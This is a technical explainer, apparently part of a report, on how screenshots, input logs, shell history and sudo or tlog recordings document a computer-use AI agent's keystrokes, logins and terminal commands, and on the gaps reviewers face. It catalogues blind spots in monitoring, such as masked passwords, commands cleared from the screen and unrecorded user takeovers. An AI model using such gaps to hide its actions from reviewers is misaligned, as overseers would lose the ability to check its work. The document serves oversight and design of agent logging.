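There is a little experimental evidence from video games on whether more frames help. In *Pixels to Keys*, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) trained models to infer which of five keys a player was pressing in the driving game Trackmania. Increasing the input from 5 frames (a quarter of a second) to 16 (0.8 seconds) did not improve the results. This is weak evidence about desktop software, because players hold keys down to steer and accelerate, and the longer clip was still under a second. The comparison also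 didn't test keystrokes without any visible effect, although the researchers mention a similar case, in which a player steers while the car is up against a wall.

Their results show how an average can hide poor detection of individual keys. The simplest network had an F1 of 0.90 for the accelerator, which players press most of the time, but 0.08 for the brake and 0.01 for the key that restarts the run. Game researchers often report only one accuracy figure for all keys, but *Pixels to Keys* argues for a separate score for each. Desktop studies have the same problem. Lu and colleagues' detector had an overall F1 of 0.78 but missed nearly all key presses.

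More video doesn't guarantee accurate labels, even for ordinary typing. Agents that Standard Intelligence trained on its inferred labels learned to type more slowly than agents trained on the contractors' data, and the company believes errors in the inferred labels are the cause. For mouse movements, the inferred labels worked better than the contractors' data.

Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Suite*, released a dataset that could answer the question about frames more directly. It contains about 55 hours of video of people using 87 desktop applications, recorded at 30 frames per second, with every keystroke logged to the millisecond. *CUA-Suite* suggests using the dataset to compare training on video with training on screenshots. Researchers could also give a model more or fewer frames around each logged keystroke and score it separately on the keystrokes that changed the screen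 and those that did not. Extra frames should help with the second group only where an effect shows up later or where the frames reveal more about what the person was doing.

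## Passwords and other masked text

Programs mask passwords so that people nearby can't read them off the screen. In a screenshot, the agent and anyone who later reviews its work also see only the mask. But a reviewer who then checks the input log may find the password there in plain text.

### How masking works

A password field usually shows a dot or an asterisk in place of each character, depending on the browser and operating system, according to MDN's *&lt;input type="password"&gt; HTML attribute value*, a reference page for web developers. The browser still holds the real text as the field's value and normally sends it to the website when the user submits the form. Developers can also use password fields for other secrets, and MDN gives examples for PINs and US Social Security numbers.

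Some browsers display each character for a moment before covering it, and some let the user reveal the whole password. A frame captured at such a moment shows the visible characters. Screen readers don't reveal masked characters either. JAWS and NVDA announce each typed character as "asterisk", according to BFIT-Bund, a German federal body for digital accessibility. JAWS also shortens an existing password to three bullets by default, so its users don't learn the password's length.

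Phones often show the last character typed, because it is easy to hit the wrong key on a small touchscreen. According to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, in apps built for Android 17 the system now hides every character by default when the user types on a physical keyboard, while touch typing has its own setting. If a phone shows the last character, a single screenshot taken after the whole password is typed reveals at most one character. A video, or a harness that takes a screenshot after each key, could capture all of them.

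An Android app, such as a banking app or password manager, can protect a window from capture by marking it with a setting called FLAG_SECURE. According to Android Developers' *Secure sensitive activities*, Android then blocks screenshots of the window and does not show it on a television or projector, and a captured image comes out blank. Micro Focus' *Android secure layout*, a help page for a tool that shows phones remotely, says that the remote view still displays protected screens on Android 8 to 11, replaces the whole screen with a message on Android 12 and 13, and leaves out only the protected part from Android 14.

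Keystrokes can still work on a screen that nobody can capture. webmate's *Secure-screen bypass*, a help page for an app-testing service, says that automated tests can typically continue on protected screens even though the recordings are blank. A script could therefore enter a password and log in without any frame showing that there was a password box. (Password prompts in terminals usually show nothing as the user types, but the rest of the terminal stays visible.)

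### What the dots reveal

The number of dots often shows the length of a password, but that helps little in guessing a good one. If the password is eight random characters from the 95 on a standard US keyboard, the eight dots could stand for any of 95⁸, or about 6.6 quadrillion, passwords.

A reviewer usually has a much easier question to answer, such as whether the agent typed the work password or the personal one. If the work password has 12 characters and the personal one has 15, seeing 12 dots rules out the complete personal password. If both have 12 characters, the number of dots doesn't show which one the agent typed.

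Masking also hides some typing errors. A viewer who knows the password's length can notice a missing or repeated character from the number of dots, but a wrong letter, two swapped letters or an active Caps Lock key leaves that number unchanged. The visible count can also be too low, because a password box is about 20 characters wide by default and the dots of a longer password may run past its edge.

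If an agent types its username into the password box, the screen capture doesn't reveal the mistake, because the next frame shows a normal-looking row of dots. The dots also look the same whether the agent typed the text, pasted it or left in place a password that the browser had filled in. If the agent types its password into the username box, however, anyone who looks at the next frame can read it.

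### One failed login

In an invented example, an agent is ordering parts from a supplier's website. One frame shows the correct email address and twelve dots in the password box. The agent presses Enter, and the next frame shows the message "Incorrect email or password" above an empty box. The reviewer doesn't know how long the correct password is.

At least eight causes fit these two frames. The table also gives the text that the model's "type" request would contain in each case.

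| Cause | Text in the model's request |
|---|---|
| The model miscopied a character | The correct password with one error |
| The model used another account's password | The other account's password |
| The model typed a customer number meant for another field | The customer number |
| The harness or the keyboard layout changed a character | The password the user supplied |
| Older text was still in the box | The password the user supplied |
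| The box cut off the end of the password | The password the user supplied |
| The user supplied an out-of-date password | The password the user supplied |
| The supplier had locked the account | The password the user supplied |

Google's sample handler clears a field by pressing Meta+A and then Backspace, which can leave older text in the box. Meta+A selects everything on a Mac, where Meta is the Command key, but the usual shortcut on Windows and Linux is Ctrl+A. On those systems, Meta+A may select nothing and Backspace may delete only one character. If the box already held five characters, four would remain, and typing an eight-character password after them would produce the twelve dots in the example.

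A password that has been cut off is just as hard to spot. Web developers can set a maximum length for a password box, and a 16-character password typed into a box with a limit of 12 would show 12 dots.

The text of the request would show a miscopied character, the wrong account's password or a misplaced customer number. In the other five cases the model requested exactly what the user had supplied, so the reviewer would need information from the harness, the page or the supplier. The reviewer may also have fewer frames than in this example. If the model requests the typing and the Enter key in one batch, the only frame may show the error message, after the dots have gone.

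### The password in the log

For tasks that require a login, Anthropic suggests giving Claude the username and password in the prompt, inside tags such as "robot_credentials". It warns that logging in increases the risk from prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in an image gives the model instructions that the user didn't write. When Claude logs in, its "type" request contains the literal password, so a log of its requests would have the password in plain text next to a screenshot that shows it as dots.

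A single login can leave many copies of a password in an application's logs. Anthropic's sample code adds each of Claude's replies to the conversation and sends the whole conversation with the next request. Suppose the prompt includes the password, Claude types it in its third reply, and the task takes 20 requests. If the application logs every request and reply in full, it stores the password 38 times: 20 times in the prompt, once in the third reply, and 17 times in later requests that repeat that reply.

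The "type" actions of OpenAI and Google also contain plain text. OpenAI advises developers to keep credentials out of page text and screenshots, and Google recommends against using its tool for any task that involves sensitive data.

A browser recording can also contain the password. AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* describes a recorder for agents' browsers that saves page changes, form interactions, network requests, and the commands that control the browser, including their parameters. If the harness types by sending such commands, the parameters could include the password, and the login request could also include it. The setup instructions contain no step for masking typed text, so a developer would be wise to check a test recording before using a real account.

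### Four ways to protect the password

Developers can remove the password from the log, give the model a placeholder, have a password manager fill in the login form, or ask the user to log in. The table compares these options with having the model type a password from the prompt, assuming the website masks the password box.

| | What the model receives | What the frames show | What the log contains |
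|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | The password | Dots | The password |
| Redacted log | The password | Dots | A label |
| Placeholder | The name of the secret | Dots | The name of the secret |
| Password manager | The login's title, username and websites | The page before and after the login | A request to fill the form, and the result |
| User takeover | No password | The page before and after the takeover | The handover, without the user's keystrokes |

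#### Redacting the log

With redaction, the agent logs in as before, but the harness replaces the password with a label before it saves the log. A harness that has the password can search the log for it directly. Browser Use, which makes software for browser agents, also searches for encoded versions, such as base64 and URL-encoded text, and the password spelled backwards. Very short secrets can also occur inside ordinary words and numbers, so Browser Use redacts values under four characters only where they stand alone.

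A harness that doesn't know the password can only search for text that looks like a secret. Many API keys start with a recognisable prefix, but a password such as "blue kettle 42" looks like ordinary text. OpenAI searches for likely secrets when somebody shares a chat from Codex, its coding agent, but its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) warn that sensitive file paths, images and other content may remain.

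If a harness redacts a log by replacing exact matches of the password with a label, the reviewer can tell from a label in a "type" request that the model copied the password correctly. A miscopied password doesn't match, so it stays in the log, and anyone who reads it may need to fix only one character to get the real password. A harness can avoid this by redacting everything the agent types into a password box, but then the reviewer can't tell whether the agent typed the correct password or, for example, a customer number.

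#### Placeholders

A placeholder keeps the password away from the model as well. In Browser Use's current version, a login works like this:

1. The developer stores the password under a name, and the model learns only the name.
2. The model asks the harness to type the secret with that name.
3. If the developer has limited the secret to certain websites, the harness checks the address of the page that will receive the keys. If it can't establish the address, it types nothing.
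4. The harness types the real password.
5. If the password appears in text that the harness returns to the model, the harness replaces it with the name.

The harness can also generate one-time codes from a secret seed that the developer stores, and it types the current six-digit code.

The model can no longer miscopy the password, and the log records the name of the secret it requested. A reviewer can therefore see whether the model chose the wrong account's secret, but not whether the developer stored the correct password under that name. A faulty harness might also type the placeholder itself, which a password box would show as dots. If the model tries to use the placeholder format from older releases, Browser Use raises an error and types nothing, which prevents one version of this mistake.

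Placeholders don't keep secrets out of screenshots. Browser Use does not redact screenshots, so the model and anyone watching the live view can read a secret typed into an ordinary text box. An older Browser Use example turned off the model's access to screenshots for this reason, but an agent that depends on screenshots can't do that. The model can also write code that reads the stored secrets, because that code runs in the same process that holds them.

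Anchor Browser, which provides browsers for agents, lets agents built on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models use placeholders. Block has a similar tool that fills in a secret without logging it. Block recommends normal typing for everything else because a recording is more useful when the text is visible.

#### Password managers

1Password, a password manager, can log Claude in to websites without the model requesting any keystrokes. Claude asks for access to a website's login. The request appears in 1Password's desktop app with the matching logins already selected, and the user can approve it, choose a different login or refuse. Claude then receives the title, username and websites of the approved login, but not the password.

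Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the form. 1Password fills in a login only on a website saved with that login, then submits the form itself and checks that the submission went through. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the boxes before Claude looks at the page again. The screen captures should therefore not show dots from the filled password.

1Password records each approval in the account's usage history, so a reviewer can see which login the user released. The saved password could still be out of date, or the user might have chosen the wrong account. A report that 1Password submitted the form also doesn't mean the website accepted the password. To check that, the reviewer needs the next frame, which should show either the account or an error message.

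#### Handing control to the user

The user can also log in themselves. OpenAI used this approach in ChatGPT agent, which it has since discontinued. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains that the agent paused at a login page and asked the user to take over the browser. OpenAI captured no screenshots until the user returned control.

The successor, ChatGPT Work, has a browser that runs on OpenAI's servers. At launch it did not accept credentials and stopped the task if a website required a login, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. In August 2026 OpenAI added a login form where the user enters the username, password and any security code. The credentials go to the remote browser, and the model never receives them.

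The day after the release, a writer for the technology site MacStories got mixed results. According to *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the form worked on an iPhone with a simple login page. On another website, the writer had to take over the browser to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. The feature didn't work at all in Safari on a Mac, and some attempts to take over failed because the interface had frozen.

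A full takeover leaves a larger gap in the record than the other methods, such as a form that accepts only login details, because nothing the user does is recorded. If an account setting differs before and after the takeover, a reviewer can't tell from the frames whether the user or the website changed it. With either method, the next frame usually shows whether the login succeeded, and sometimes which account it opened.

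A login may last for many tasks. OpenAI's browser can stay signed in, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026) describes saving a signed-in session and reusing it later. The later sessions then have no password to protect, but their logs also contain no login, so the reviewer has to know whose session the agent was using.

### Session replay

Website owners use session-replay tools to see how visitors use their pages. These tools commonly record the page's text and layout and rebuild the page later, instead of filming the screen, so they can mask text before it leaves the visitor's browser. PostHog's *Privacy controls* describes masking text this way, so that the company never receives it.

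The tools differ in how much they mask by default. PostHog masks input boxes, and Sentry masks all text as well. DevRev masks only boxes for email addresses, phone numbers and passwords. Datadog's *Session Replay Privacy Options* describes three settings for websites:

- The default masks all text, input and images, and replaces the text with the letter X.
- A middle setting leaves most of the page readable but replaces the contents of each input box with three asterisks.
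- The least private setting records the page unmasked.

Under all three settings, Datadog masks the text in password, email and phone boxes and in boxes that the developer has marked as holding payment card details. Nobody can recover the masked text later.

If an agent places an order on a website that uses Datadog's default setting, the website's replay hides the delivery address and quantity that the agent's own screenshots show. The middle setting also hides the length of the password, because it shows three asterisks whether the box contains eight characters or twenty. A website's replay can help confirm which pages the agent visited, but it is of little use for finding typing errors.

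### When typing counts as sending

OpenAI tells developers to treat typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it, even if nobody has submitted the form. According to *Computer use*, an earlier version of OpenAI's developer guide, an agent should normally do as much safe work as it can and ask the user just before a risky step, such as sending a message. With sensitive data, it should ask before typing and say which data it will share, who will receive it and why.

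The rule covers passwords, one-time codes, API keys, contact details, medical information and precise locations. Users can approve a login in advance in their first prompt. OpenAI wants the user to perform the final step of a password change.

The rule makes technical sense because a web page can read a box while somebody is typing in it. MDN's page on password boxes includes a short script that copies the contents of a masked box into visible text after every change. A website could use a similar script to send each character to its server before anyone presses Enter. Clearing the box afterwards would not delete the characters already sent.

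A frame that shows a completed form and an unused Submit button can give a false sense of safety. If the agent typed a password or a medical detail into the wrong website, that website may already have it. For developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions, Anthropic advises checking before each action in a batch. If the harness waits for the next screenshot before asking, the agent may already have typed the password and pressed Enter.

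## Commands typed in a terminal

A terminal is a window in which people type commands as text. A program inside it, called the shell, reads each command and either carries it out or starts another program to do so. Unlike passwords and shortcuts such as Ctrl+S, commands usually appear on the screen as the agent types them, so a frame often contains a whole command. But many commands print nothing when they succeed, and the command on the screen can leave out details that the shell fills in later, such as the names of the files to delete.

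### How much desktop work can go through a terminal

Epoch AI, a research institute, examined OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 computer-use tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. About 15% of the tasks, or roughly 54, need only a terminal. In one, the agent must use the command line to force a frozen word processor to quit. Another 30% are meant to be done through windows and menus, but the agent can replace much of that work with terminal commands and short Python scripts.

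These figures describe what an agent could do, and Epoch AI did not count how often agents actually did this. It found that models with a tool for running code scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard than models limited to the mouse and keyboard. Some models without such a tool installed Python packages for editing spreadsheets. The figures come from a version of OSWorld after its July 2025 revision. All the tasks use Linux, so the share could be quite different for office work on Windows.

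One OSWorld task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet that is already open in LibreOffice Calc with the value above it. If the agent edits the file with a script, the Calc window normally keeps displaying the version it loaded. A frame would then show blank cells in a file that no longer has any. The agent can still pass, because OSWorld evaluates only the final state of the machine.

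### Echo

Echo is a terminal's display of typed characters. On Linux, a pseudo-terminal carries keystrokes from the terminal window to the shell and text back to the window. If the agent presses "l", the window sends the letter through the pseudo-terminal but draws it only when the operating system or the shell sends a copy back.

The text that appears in a terminal after a keypress may not match the key. Pressing the Up arrow sends the shell a short code, and Bash, the usual shell on Ubuntu, responds by displaying the previous command. No text appears when someone types a password that a program is reading.

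### Commands that print nothing

Many Unix commands print a message only if something goes wrong. O'Reilly's *cp*, a reference entry for the copy command, lists its standard output as "Not used". The commands for changing permissions and deleting files are normally just as quiet. Suppose a frame shows this:

```
ana@desk:~/reports$ cp march.ods backup/
ana@desk:~/reports$ chmod 600 salaries.ods
ana@desk:~/reports$ rm old-prices.ods
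ana@desk:~/reports$
```

The text up to each dollar sign is the prompt, which Bash prints when it is ready for a command. The agent has entered commands to copy a spreadsheet to a backup folder, restrict a salary file so that only its owner can read or change it, and delete an old price list. The last prompt means that the deletion command has finished, but nothing on the screen confirms that any of the three commands worked.

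The lack of an error message is still good evidence. Suppose 5% of an agent's copy commands fail, and 98% of those failures produce a message. If there is no message, the probability that the copy failed is

(0.05 × 0.02) / (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. An unchanged screen after Ctrl+S can be much less informative.

Some commands fail without printing anything. With the option -f, rm prints no error when a file doesn't exist, so an agent that misspells the name gets a new prompt as usual and the intended file isn't deleted. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar problem with permissions, where a screenshot may show the command but not whether the change took effect. For example, USB sticks in the FAT format can't store Linux permissions, but one Linux setting makes chmod report success on them anyway.

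Even when all three commands work, the frame leaves out what the files were like before.

| Command | After success | Not in the frame |
|---|---|---|
| cp | The backup folder contains the current spreadsheet | Whether the copy replaced an older backup of the same name |
| chmod | Only the owner can read the salary file | Who could read it before |
| rm | The price list has gone from the folder | What it contained, and whether another copy exists |

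Some commands have an option that makes them print more. In MKS Software's version of cp, for instance, -v prints the name of each file as the program processes it.

The commands may not stay in view for long. A terminal window often has about 24 lines, so a command that lists 200 files pushes everything above it off the screen. If the agent runs the three commands and then empties the window by typing "clear", all in a single batch of actions, the next frame shows only a prompt, and no frame contains the commands. Someone who has only the frames can't scroll back to find them, though a person at the machine may be able to.

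### Password prompts

The program sudo runs a command with another user's rights, usually those of the administrator account, root. It often asks for a password first. ManKier's *sudoers*, an online copy of the manual page for sudo's settings, explains that sudo stops displaying typed characters until the user presses Enter, as most Unix programs do when they read a password. Some people think sudo has hung because nothing happens as they type. An optional setting, pwfeedback, gives visual feedback for each key, but this may let an onlooker see how long the password is.

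With sudo's default settings, a screen capture of the password prompt looks the same whether the agent has typed nothing, half the password or all of it without pressing Enter. An agent that sees the empty prompt and assumes its typing failed might type the password again. If it then presses Enter, sudo reads both copies as a single password and rejects it, which uses up one of the three attempts it allows by default.

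After someone enters a correct password, sudo by default doesn't prompt for it again in the same terminal for five minutes. This can expose the password if an agent repeats a batch that types a short sudo command, presses Enter, types the password and presses Enter again. The batch works the first time. If the agent sends it again two minutes later, sudo runs the command without a prompt, and Bash may already be waiting for the next command when the password arrives. Bash then displays the password as ordinary text, tries to run it as a command, and normally adds it to the command history.

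### From logged keys to the command that ran

An input log can contain every key and still not identify the command. Pressing Up steps back through earlier commands (LinuxConfig, *How to manage Bash history*), so "Up, Enter" repeats whatever came last. Tab completes a partly typed name. After the user presses Enter, Bash replaces wildcards such as \* with matching file names and variables such as $KIND with stored text.

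In an invented example, an agent is deleting draft documents from several folders. The log contains these actions:

1. Type "cd ../inv".
2. Press Tab, then Enter.
3. Press Up three times, then Enter.

Judging by the log, the agent probably changed folders (cd means "change directory") and then repeated something. A reviewer needs several more facts to work out which command ran.

| Extra fact | What it adds |
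|---|---|
| The agent was in the folder quotes, and "invoices" was the only name beside it that began with "inv" | Tab completed the command to `cd ../invoices/` |
| Before this, the agent had run `rm $KIND-*.csv` in another folder and then `cd ../quotes` | The third Up brought back `rm $KIND-*.csv` |
| KIND contained the word "draft" | The command became `rm draft-*.csv` |
| The invoices folder contained draft-april.csv, draft-may.csv and final-april.csv | The command that ran was `rm draft-april.csv draft-may.csv` |

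A frame taken at the end would show the first two results, because Bash displays completed and recalled commands. It would not show the value of KIND or the names of the deleted files.

The same keys could have deleted different files. If there had also been a folder called "inventory", two folders would have matched "inv" and Tab would have added nothing. Bash would have tried to enter a folder called "inv", failed, and stayed in the quotes folder. Pressing Up three times would still have brought back the deletion command, which would have removed the draft quotes. The frame would show the error message from cd, but the input log would be identical.

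Depending on its settings, Bash may leave certain commands out of its history, such as immediate repeats, so pressing Up three times can bring up a different line. Some systems also define `rm` as shorthand for `rm -i`, which asks before each deletion.

### What each record contains

A reviewer may have other records besides the frames and the harness's log. The table shows what each would contain for the deletion in the example.

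| Record | Entry | Not in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal output | `rm $KIND-*.csv` after a prompt | The files deleted |
| Typed input | Three codes for Up, and one for Enter | The command |
| Shell history | `rm $KIND-*.csv` | The folder, the files and the result |
| Exit status | 0 | Which command ran |
| Started programs | `rm draft-april.csv draft-may.csv` | The keys pressed, and sometimes the folder |

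#### Terminal output

A recording of terminal output keeps text that disappears from the screen when the window scrolls or the agent clears it. asciinema, an open-source recorder, saves the output as text instead of video. tlog, another recorder, starts the user's shell inside a pseudo-terminal and logs what passes between the shell and the real terminal, according to ManKier's *tlog-rec-session*. Because the output includes the echo of what is typed, these recordings contain most typed commands even if they store no keystrokes. They miss commands that put no text on the terminal.

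Replays can misrepresent timing. ManKier's manual page *asciinema-record* describes an option that shortens long pauses during playback but keeps the original timing in the file. A reviewer matching a command to a screenshot should use the times in the file.

#### Shell history

According to GNU's *Bash History Facilities*, Bash adds a command to its history before it fills in variables, so the history in the example contains `$KIND`, not "draft". However, Bash replaces its own shorthand for earlier commands before saving the command. If the agent types `sudo !!`, where `!!` stands for the previous command, the history contains `sudo` followed by that command in full.

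Bash's history list holds 500 commands by default. According to an older edition of the GNU manual, Bash copies the list to a file when an interactive shell exits. A harness that shuts down a virtual machine abruptly at the end of a task may lose the commands from the last session. The history also leaves out anything the agent typed into another program, such as a text editor or a Python prompt.

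#### Exit status

Every program returns a number, called its exit status, when it finishes. Zero normally means success, and MKS Software lists 1 for a failed copy, for instance when `cp` can't find a file. Bash stores the latest exit status, and an agent can print it by typing `echo $?`. This would reveal a failed copy whose error message went to a file instead of the screen, but not the misspelled name in the earlier example, because `rm -f` returns zero when the file does not exist.

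The exit status of a whole session is much less useful. By default, asciinema returns zero whatever happened during the recording. It can instead return the recorded session's status, but for a shell that is normally the status of the last command, so if a copy fails and the agent then lists the folder successfully, the session still ends with zero.

#### Started programs

On Linux, the shell starts a program through the execve system call, which passes the program its arguments as a list. Bash replaces variables and wildcards before making the call, so a record of these calls contains the actual file names. For the deletion in the example, no other record in the table contains those names.

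Sudo can log commands started by a program it runs, but the setting for this, log_subcmds, is off by default. With it off, if an agent opens a root shell through sudo and runs ten commands there, sudo's event log contains only one entry, for the shell.

Some commands, such as `cd`, run inside the shell and don't start a program. Bash also handles `echo 0 > total.txt` itself, overwriting the file. A Python script usually appears as one program with one list of arguments, however many files it changes. This leaves out much of the work in OSWorld's spreadsheet tasks, where a single script can replace dozens of clicks.

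File names without a full path can also be ambiguous, since draft-april.csv might exist in both the quotes and invoices folders. According to Debian's sudo manual page, a session log stores the folder where the user started sudo. If the agent later changes folders inside a root shell, the reviewer has to find the cd command in the output or the typed input.

### Passwords in terminal recordings

Sudo can record a session's input and output separately. In a Sudo (2022) example, an administrator opens a recorded root shell and changes the password of a user called "bla". The replay shows the prompt "New password:" with nothing after it, just as the screen did. But the file of typed input contains this:

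```
passwd bla^Mblabla^Mblabla^M^D
```

In the recorded keystrokes, ^M is Enter and ^D is Ctrl+D, which closes the shell. The new password, "blabla", appears twice because the program prompted for it twice. Debian's manual page warns that sudo stores such passwords unencrypted and recommends recording only the output in most cases.

Administrators can also tell sudo to hide passwords. It then looks for a password prompt in the output and writes a star for each key, until the user presses Enter or a character appears on the screen. In a second session, the file contained this:

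```
passwd bla^M********^M********^M^D
```

The stars still reveal the length of the password. The method also fails if a program prints something while the user types, such as a star for each character. Sudo's default pattern looks for the word "password", so it would miss a prompt for a "passphrase" or a PIN unless an administrator adds patterns for those. In October 2025, the sudo project changed its development version to hide passwords by default (Sudo, 2025).

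The other recorders avoid the problem mainly by not recording input unless somebody asks for it.

| Recorder | Records typed input by default | Passwords when input recording is on |
|---|---|---|
| sudo | No | Recorded, unless sudo hides them |
| tlog | No | Recorded |
| asciinema | No | Recorded |

The entry for tlog follows Red Hat's *Getting started with Session Recording on RHEL*, which warns that turning on input recording captures all passwords. SIMP's *Session Audit*, the documentation of a security toolkit for Linux, says instead that tlog records nothing while echo is off. It says the same of pam_tty_audit, a Linux module that logs keystrokes. Administrators can check their own system by typing a made-up password and looking for it in the log.

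A recorder that skips keys while echo is off keeps the password out of the log, but a reviewer can't tell whether the agent typed a wrong password or none at all. The terminal output helps, because sudo prints "Sorry, try again." after a wrong password.

Sudo's recordings can also be incomplete for reasons unrelated to passwords. Sudo holds log data in memory before writing it to disk, so a crash can cut off the end of a session unless sudo is set to write immediately. Its keystroke log stays empty if a command runs without a terminal, as happens when a harness sends a single command to a remote machine over ssh. Sudo also doesn't record commands that an agent runs without it.

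Some systems lack sudo's session recording. According to Simplified Guide, sudo-rs, a separate implementation of sudo, does not support it. Debian (2025) plans to remove the feature from its sudo package because few users need it, and expects most people who upgrade from Debian 13 to Debian 14 to lose it.

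## What the agent's input log records

A log entry that reads "key, ctrl+s" identifies the keystroke even when the screen captures show no sign of a save. But depending on where the developer put the logger, the entry may mean that the model output a Ctrl+S action, that the harness sent the keystroke, or that a program received it.

### Four places to record a keystroke

Developers can record a keystroke when the model requests it, when the harness carries out the request, or when the operating system handles the key events. On a web page, they can also record it when the browser passes those events to the page. The table shows what each record would contain if an agent pressed Ctrl+S in a web-based text editor.

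| Record | Entry for Ctrl+S | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's request | A "key" call with the text "ctrl+s" | What the model wanted to press | Whether the harness pressed anything |
| Harness's execution | The command to the input tool, its time and any error | Keys that the harness translated, added or left out | Whether a program received the keys |
| Operating-system events | Ctrl down, S down, S up, Ctrl up | Exact order and timing, including keys from scripts | The model's request, and often the receiving window |
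| Browser events | "s" with Ctrl held, and the page element that received it | Evidence that the page got the key | Keys that went to other programs or to the browser itself |

None of these entries shows whether the editor saved the document.

#### Requests and executed actions

The model's requests are the easiest to log because they reach the harness as structured data. Logging executed actions takes more work, but it also captures keys the model never requested, such as the select-all and Backspace that Google's sample handler adds before typing. As of September 2026, Google's guide recommends logging both the actions the model suggested and all actions executed, along with prompts, screenshots and safety responses.

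Google's sample code records much less. For each action, it prints the action's name and the model's stated purpose, but not the text or keys. It also prints "Executing" before it tries to handle the action, so the line appears even for a hotkey that the sample can't press.

Anthropic recommends logging all actions and provides a short Python function that records each action's type, parameters and result. It writes entries at the "info" level, which Python ignores by default, so a developer who copies the function has to enable that level to get a log. Anthropic leaves the storage of screenshots and keyboard input to the developer, who has to save them during the session to be able to review them later. They also need protection because they may include passwords.

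The best place for the logger is a point that every action passes through. In an example from OpenAI, a single adapter connects the harness to a remote desktop run by the company Daytona, and the model never communicates with the desktop directly. A logger in that adapter would record all the clicks, text and key presses that the harness sends.

#### Operating-system events

On Windows, a logger can install a low-level keyboard hook, a function that Windows calls for each key event. The function receives a virtual-key code, a scan code, a timestamp, some flags and an extra value, according to Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)*. One of the flags marks injected events, which come from software instead of a keyboard.

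If a user takes over from the agent partway through a task, this flag can help separate their keystrokes from the agent's. But remote-control software may inject the user's keystrokes too, and a harness that types through a virtual machine's emulated keyboard may leave the flag unset.

The hook also doesn't show which window gets the key. Windows calls the hook before determining where to send the message, according to Microsoft's *Why aren't low-level hooks injected?* (2005). A logger can record which window has focus at that moment, but the focus may change before the key arrives.

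A Windows log can stop without warning. The logger's hook has a limited time to process each event, at most one second on newer versions of Windows. If it takes longer, Windows 7 and later remove it, and the logger cannot detect the removal, according to Microsoft's *LowLevelKeyboardProc callback function*. The log would then look as if the agent had stopped typing. A reviewer can catch this by checking whether the harness sent any keys after the last entry.

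On Linux, a logger that reads the keyboard's device files misses everything an agent types through xdotool, because xdotool sends keystrokes directly to the display system. The logger has to record keystrokes from the display system instead.

#### Browser events

A script on a web page can listen for key events, which include the key and the page element that received it. Of the four records, this one comes closest to the delivered input. It doesn't cover desktop programs or keys that the browser normally handles without passing them to the page, such as Ctrl+T for a new tab.

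Some harnesses enter text without pressing any keys. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model fills in a visitor badge for Mira. Its "type" request specifies the field as well as the text, so a reviewer doesn't have to work out where the keyboard focus was. But the sample carries out the request with a function that puts the whole text into the field at once, so a log of key presses would be empty even though the field contains "Mira". A logger that also listens for changes to the field would record the entry.

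### What the harness returns after a keystroke

The harness's reply to the model is usually part of the log, and the large developers' tools differ in how much it contains.

| | What the model requests | Identifier | Stated purpose | Reply after a keystroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's toolset | Single actions, often several at once | One per action | None in the action | "OK" or an error is enough |
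| Google's Gemini 3.x tool | Single actions, sometimes several at once | One per action | The "intent" field | In the sample code, the page's address and a screenshot |
| OpenAI's computer tool | An ordered list of actions | One per list | None in the action | One screenshot for the whole list |
| OpenAI's code execution | A script | One per script | None, apart from comments in the code | Whatever text and images the script outputs |

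With Anthropic's toolset, an error is more informative than an "OK". Suppose Claude requests a click, some text and Ctrl+S in one reply, and the typing fails. The application should return the normal result for the click, an error for the typing, and "Not executed: an earlier computer action in this turn failed" for Ctrl+S. A reviewer then knows the harness never tried to press Ctrl+S. Google's sample code continues after an error, so a failed action in its log doesn't mean the later keys weren't pressed.

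A command to press a key may press it before failing, so an error doesn't prove that the key went unpressed. For this reason, one of OpenAI's sample handlers releases a key even if the command to press it failed.

Repeated screenshots can also mislead a reviewer. Google's sample takes one screenshot after all the actions in a batch and attaches it to every result, so a batch of four actions puts four identical screenshots in the log. A reviewer who thought each was taken right after its own action would conclude that the first action made all the changes and the other three did nothing.

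The log may also contain approvals. Google's tool can require the user's confirmation before a risky action, and the application then adds an acknowledgement to the result. In the sample code, the function for asking the user is a placeholder that only prints a message and returns "CONTINUE". If a developer forgets to replace it, the log will record approvals that nobody gave.

### The intent field

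Every Gemini 3.x action has an "intent" field containing the model's stated reason for the action. In Google's example, the intent of a click is "Click the search box to type the destination." The field can be even more useful for keystrokes, because the same key often has several uses. If an agent presses Esc while a menu is open over an email draft, the intent "Close the menu" suggests that the keystroke wasn't meant to discard the draft.

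The model writes the intent before the harness acts, so the intent field can't describe the outcome. An entry with the intent "Save the letter" would be the same whether the program saved the letter, ignored the key or never received it. The stated intent could also be wrong. But a reviewer can compare it with the next frame. If the intent was "Close the menu" and the draft has disappeared, something has probably gone wrong.

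Anthropic's actions don't have this field. Claude can write a sentence or two alongside its actions. Developers can also ask for a summary of its thinking, which the newer models leave out by default. This text may cover several actions, so a reviewer might have to work out which part explains a particular keystroke.

### When the model writes a script

If GPT-6 Astra operates the computer by writing scripts, as OpenAI recommends, the request log contains code such as this invented example, which uses PyAutoGUI, a Python library for controlling the mouse and keyboard:

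```python
for amount in amounts:
    pyautogui.write(amount)
    pyautogui.press("tab")
if needs_saving:
    pyautogui.hotkey("ctrl", "s")
```

The script types each amount into a form, presses Tab after each one, and presses Ctrl+S if the document needs saving. A reviewer can't tell from the code which keys the script pressed. If the amounts are "12", "7" and "30" and the document needs saving, the script types five digits and presses Tab three times and Ctrl+S once. If the list is empty and the document doesn't need saving, it presses nothing. The amounts may not appear in the script, because OpenAI's setup keeps variables between calls and an earlier script could have set them.

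To record the actual keys, developers can give the script their own functions for keyboard input. This one logs each key before and after pressing it:

```python
def press(key):
    n = next(counter)
    write_entry(call_id, n, "start", key, time.time())
    try:
        pyautogui.press(key)
        write_entry(call_id, n, "sent", key, time.time())
    except Exception as error:
        write_entry(call_id, n, "error", str(error), time.time())
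        raise
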